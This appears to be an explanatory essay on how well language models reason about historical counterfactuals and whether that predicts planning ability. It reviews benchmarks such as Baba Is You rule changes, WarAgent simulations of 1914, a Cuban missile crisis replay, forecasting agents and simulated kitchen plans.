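A planner has to work out what would follow from actions nobody has taken. Answering a historical counterfactual requires similar reasoning about the past, so a model that fails at it might also plan badly. But the two tasks differ, so failure at one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Before and after a decision

On 22 October 1962, Kennedy had to forecast, from what he knew that day, what would happen if he intervened with an air strike on Cuba. A historian who asks whether a strike would have turned out better than the blockade is, unlike Kennedy, asking a counterfactual question in the strict sense. The historian also knows that Khrushchev backed down, which is evidence about how he would have reacted to a strike.

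Of the tests with known answers, the changed Freeciv games required models to make forecasts like Kennedy's, while Yanjie He's questions about past policies were closer to the ones the historian asks.

Forecasting is easier than reasoning about historical counterfactuals in one respect, since a model has no memory of next year's events to revert to. The ferry example also shows that a planner can sometimes do without strict counterfactuals. The south channel's 15-minute average was no use for judging today's crossing, but it is the best estimate for tomorrow's, because nobody knows yet what the current will be.

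Counterfactuals can help a planner learn from a particular attempt. *Counterfactual World Models* tested this in simulated control tasks, such as steering an underwater vehicle to a mooring in a current. After observing one attempt, the system had to choose the command that would have worked in the same conditions. A model that used the observed outcome succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictive model. Even a planner given the simulator's exact rules, but not the outcome, succeeded in only 14–23%.

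In simulations without disturbances such as currents, the same correction made replanning 4 to 15 points less successful, though it still improved second attempts at the same event by 13 to 58 points. The correction helps a planner only if whatever disrupted the last attempt also affects the action being considered. Khrushchev's retreat is good evidence about a strike on Cuba that same week, but much weaker evidence about a crisis with a different Soviet leader.

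### Familiar words, unfamiliar rules

Reversion has a close counterpart in planning, which is acting on the usual rules after they have changed. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are word blocks on the board. If the blocks spell WALL IS STOP, walls block the player, and pushing one of the words away makes the walls passable. Some levels had rules that fit the words' ordinary meanings, some had rules that contradicted them, such as LAVA IS SAFE, and some required the player to change the rules while solving them.

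| Share of levels solved | Usual rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing its moves | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Small model trained on paired rules, with a search program | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |

Contradictory rules made the game harder for people too, but Gemini's score fell much further, from 28 of 45 levels to 6. Writing a program helped, perhaps because a line of code that sets a wall to "passable" has fewer associations than the English word "wall".

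Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly models of different sizes preferred the move that the rules called for over the move that the words suggested. In each of three model families, the largest model did worse than the smaller ones when the rules were in English, but better when they were in code. The test used fairly old open models and only 45 scenarios, so the result may not hold for the newest systems. Still, it suggests that a model with more stored knowledge can have more trouble setting it aside.

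The small model in the last row had 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 600 paired examples, in which the same board appeared with opposite rules, so that it could not guess the rules from the picture. The model wrote a simulation of the game, and an ordinary search program used the simulation to find the moves, so much of the model's success is due to the search program. A version without the paired training solved 60.0% of the contradictory levels, only seven levels fewer, and that difference could be due to chance.

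### Withdrawing a fact halfway

Plans also rest on information that later turns out to be wrong. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden. In a simple one, the program picks a number from 1 to 4. Suppose it tells the model that the number is odd, then that it is greater than 2, and then that the second statement was wrong. The model should change its answer from 3 to 1, still using the fact that the number is odd.

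This correction requires the model to sort facts in the same way as the Sarajevo questions do. It is not a counterfactual, though, because the model learns that something was false rather than supposing it.

Another of Fan and colleagues' tests is closer to a counterfactual. They gave each model all the evidence and asked which observations it could do without, which amounts to asking whether the answer would still have followed if an observation had been missing. They then deleted those observations and had the model solve the game again. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered performance.

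| Model | Irrelevant text added | One observation corrected | "Unnecessary" evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 16.7 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.3 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 24.3 |

Every model's performance fell more after a correction than after irrelevant text was added, and it fell most after the deletion of evidence the model had called unnecessary. The models had marked between 62% and 83% of the observations for deletion, so they far too often judged that a conclusion would hold without its supporting evidence. Some failures came from formatting rather than reasoning, and Gemini broke the required answer format 316 times. Timeouts were rare for all four models.

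### How long a simulation stays accurate

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to predict each state from the one before, so small errors can add up. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to simulate text-based environments, including household tasks and a mock online shop. An agent first completed a task inside the simulator. The researchers then replayed its actions in the actual environment and divided their success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked there from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded as often as the agent did when working directly in the actual environment.

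| Environment | Single steps predicted exactly | Ratio for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

If every wrong step ruined the task, a simulator that was right on 79% of steps would complete only about 9% of ten-step tasks. The shop did much better, so many errors must have been harmless. The text adventures did better still, partly because the same state can be described in several ways and an exact match counts only one. The ratio measures success on whole tasks, so it can't be used to tell how many steps a simulation can run before it becomes unreliable.

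The simulators were less reliable for agents that behaved unusually. Li and colleagues had trained them on sessions recorded with GPT-4o, and in the shop the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o mini was 0.16. Training on sessions from a mixture of agents raised its ratio on the science tasks from 0.49 to 0.81. This unreliability is a problem for planning, because a planner may most need to simulate actions that nobody has tried.

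General-purpose models also did worse than specially trained simulators. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 77.0% of household steps and 56.7% of shop steps. The simulators had learned from at least 40,000 sessions in each environment, and no such collection exists for diplomatic crises.

### Crises and leaders

Political plans depend on what other people will do. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-4 play the governments of 1914. They disguised the countries' names so that the model would be less likely to recall what happened. Each copy had a profile of its country and could form alliances, mobilize or declare war. The researchers then changed the event that opened the game.

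| Opening event | Runs in which a war broke out |
|---|---|
| Assassination of the archduke | 7 of 7 |
| Austrian and Russian troops clash over the Dardanelles | 2 of 3 |
| A British ship sinks in a dispute with Germany | 1 of 3 |
| Nothing special | 0 of 3 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be chance, so the agents did respond to the trigger. The rows between them are only weak evidence. If the real chance of war were 30%, three runs would still all be peaceful about a third of the time. Hua and colleagues noticed that every country mobilized even when nothing had happened, and concluded that a war like the First World War was bound to come eventually. But their standard instructions told the agents that they were playing a virtual war game, which may have encouraged them to arm.

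Changing the agents' instructions had a larger effect than changing the countries. Agents told to consider aggressive action declared war in the first round, while cautious agents did not declare war in ten rounds. Cutting Germany's army to a third of its size barely altered when Germany entered the war, and tripling France's army made France no more willing to fight. Historians disagree about which way a bigger army would have pushed a government in 1914, but few would expect it to make no difference. A planner whose forecasts depend more on the tone of its prompt than on the size of the armies would be a poor guide. GPT-4 is now old, so the test is worth repeating on newer models.

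*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replayed the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis with agents for the United States and the Soviet Union. The standard run ended in peace with continued tension, as the real crisis did. When the researchers made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, fighting broke out between 23 and 24 October and the crisis ended in a limited conflict.

The design makes it hard to tell whether the agents followed the premise of a hardline Kennedy through to its consequences, though they appear to have done so. A supervising agent compared each run with a script and introduced events to bring it back when it strayed, so the peaceful ending of the standard run was partly built in. The standard run also showed a higher risk of war on 23 and 24 October, when the script scheduled such events. The hardline Kennedy changed the agents' decisions less than the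 new ending suggests. On one measure, their similarity to the historical decisions fell only from 53.5 to 50.9 out of 100.

Forecasts of real events avoid this problem, because the outcomes become known. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 and a frozen collection of web pages from before the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of four agents. Expert forecasters then read its answers to 130 questions on which it had done especially badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a stronger system the researchers built. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of those answers. The main weaknesses were in judging leaders' incentives, whether leaders would do what they had announced, and how institutions work.

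One question was whether Nigerian university lecturers, already on a two-week warning strike, would call another national strike before the end of the year. Their union's president had said the next stage would be "total". Opus 4.6 put the chance at 72%. But the president had also said the union would meet again before deciding, and talks had made progress on five of its seven demands. The stronger system estimated 30%, and no new strike followed.

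In the other published case, Opus 4.6 gave a long-delayed Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house. Its reasoning didn't address why the government might want the bill passed then. Brazil was about to host the United Nations climate summit, and the bill passed twelve days before the summit opened.

The experts looked only at bad forecasts, so 24 in 130 is not the agent's usual error rate. Many of the questions were about politics and policy, which may be why errors about leaders stood out. Still, the same mistake would matter in an alternative 1914, where a model that took Conrad von Hötzendorf's calls for war as a plan would predict an early attack on Serbia even if the archduke had lived. Unlike reversion, this weakness should affect both forecasts and historical counterfactuals.

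### When a planner can try again

These failures matter less for an agent that can act, look at the result and correct itself, because it needs much less foresight. Coding agents already complete long tasks by running a program, reading the error message and changing the code. In Fan and colleagues' games, Gemini 3.1 Pro started with only the rules and still solved 74% of them by asking questions. When Li and colleagues started the shop simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

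The reply also weakens the *Baba Is You* result, because the models had to plan without seeing the effect of any move. An agent playing one move at a time would soon discover that it could walk through a wall, even if it had assumed otherwise.

An agent can correct an error only if it notices it in time. In *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), six models wrote complete plans for 100 recipes, which a program then carried out in a simulated kitchen. Some mistakes, such as chopping without a knife, stopped the plan at once. Others triggered no error message. For example, a robot might slice raw chicken and then cut salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, and no later step would make the salad safe.

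Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without any error. Between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained a silent error, and most of these errors could not be undone. Prompting the models to work out the state of the kitchen before each action reduced silent failures by up to 72%.

That prompt may have worked for reasons other than foresight. Simply having GPT-5.4 check its draft against a list of common mistakes cut the number of its plans with silent errors from 56 to 14. The same check did little for weaker models, and the number of Gemini 3 Flash's plans with irreversible errors rose from 20 to 24.

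Simulating an irreversible step can help too. Buying something in the mock shop ended the task, so Li and colleagues let agents test a purchase in the simulator first. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two such tests, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained at most four points. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports larger gains from training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a bad push can leave a box permanently stuck. Models trained to compare several long imagined futures solved 60% of two-box levels with such traps, against 22% for models trained to imagine only one.

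Kennedy could not test his options during the Cuban Missile Crisis before choosing one. He could not have undone an air strike and tried a blockade instead. A blockade left time to watch the Soviet reaction. A planner with poor foresight can sometimes compensate by choosing reversible steps, but it still needs enough foresight to tell which steps are reversible.

### Do counterfactual scores predict planning?

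None of these experiments tested the same models on both historical counterfactuals and planning, and published studies that do so are hard to find. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) comes close in design by including counterfactual questions in a planning test. It marks answers on whether they use the stated condition, predict a specific outcome and explain the link. It also checks that the model has not given advice on recovering from a mistake instead of a prediction, which usefully separates foresight from correction.

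A simple correlation between reversion and planning would be inconclusive, since general ability could explain it, as with Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds. With 20 models and an adjustment for general ability, the correlation would have to reach about 0.46 before a tester could distinguish it from chance.

A training experiment would be more informative. A developer could train a model on historical premises until it reverts less, then test it on new *Baba Is You* levels. If the two skills share a cause, its score should rise on levels with contradictory rules and stay about the same on levels with the usual ones. If both scores rise equally, the training probably improved the model's general puzzle-solving. If neither rises, the model may have learned only how to answer questions about history.
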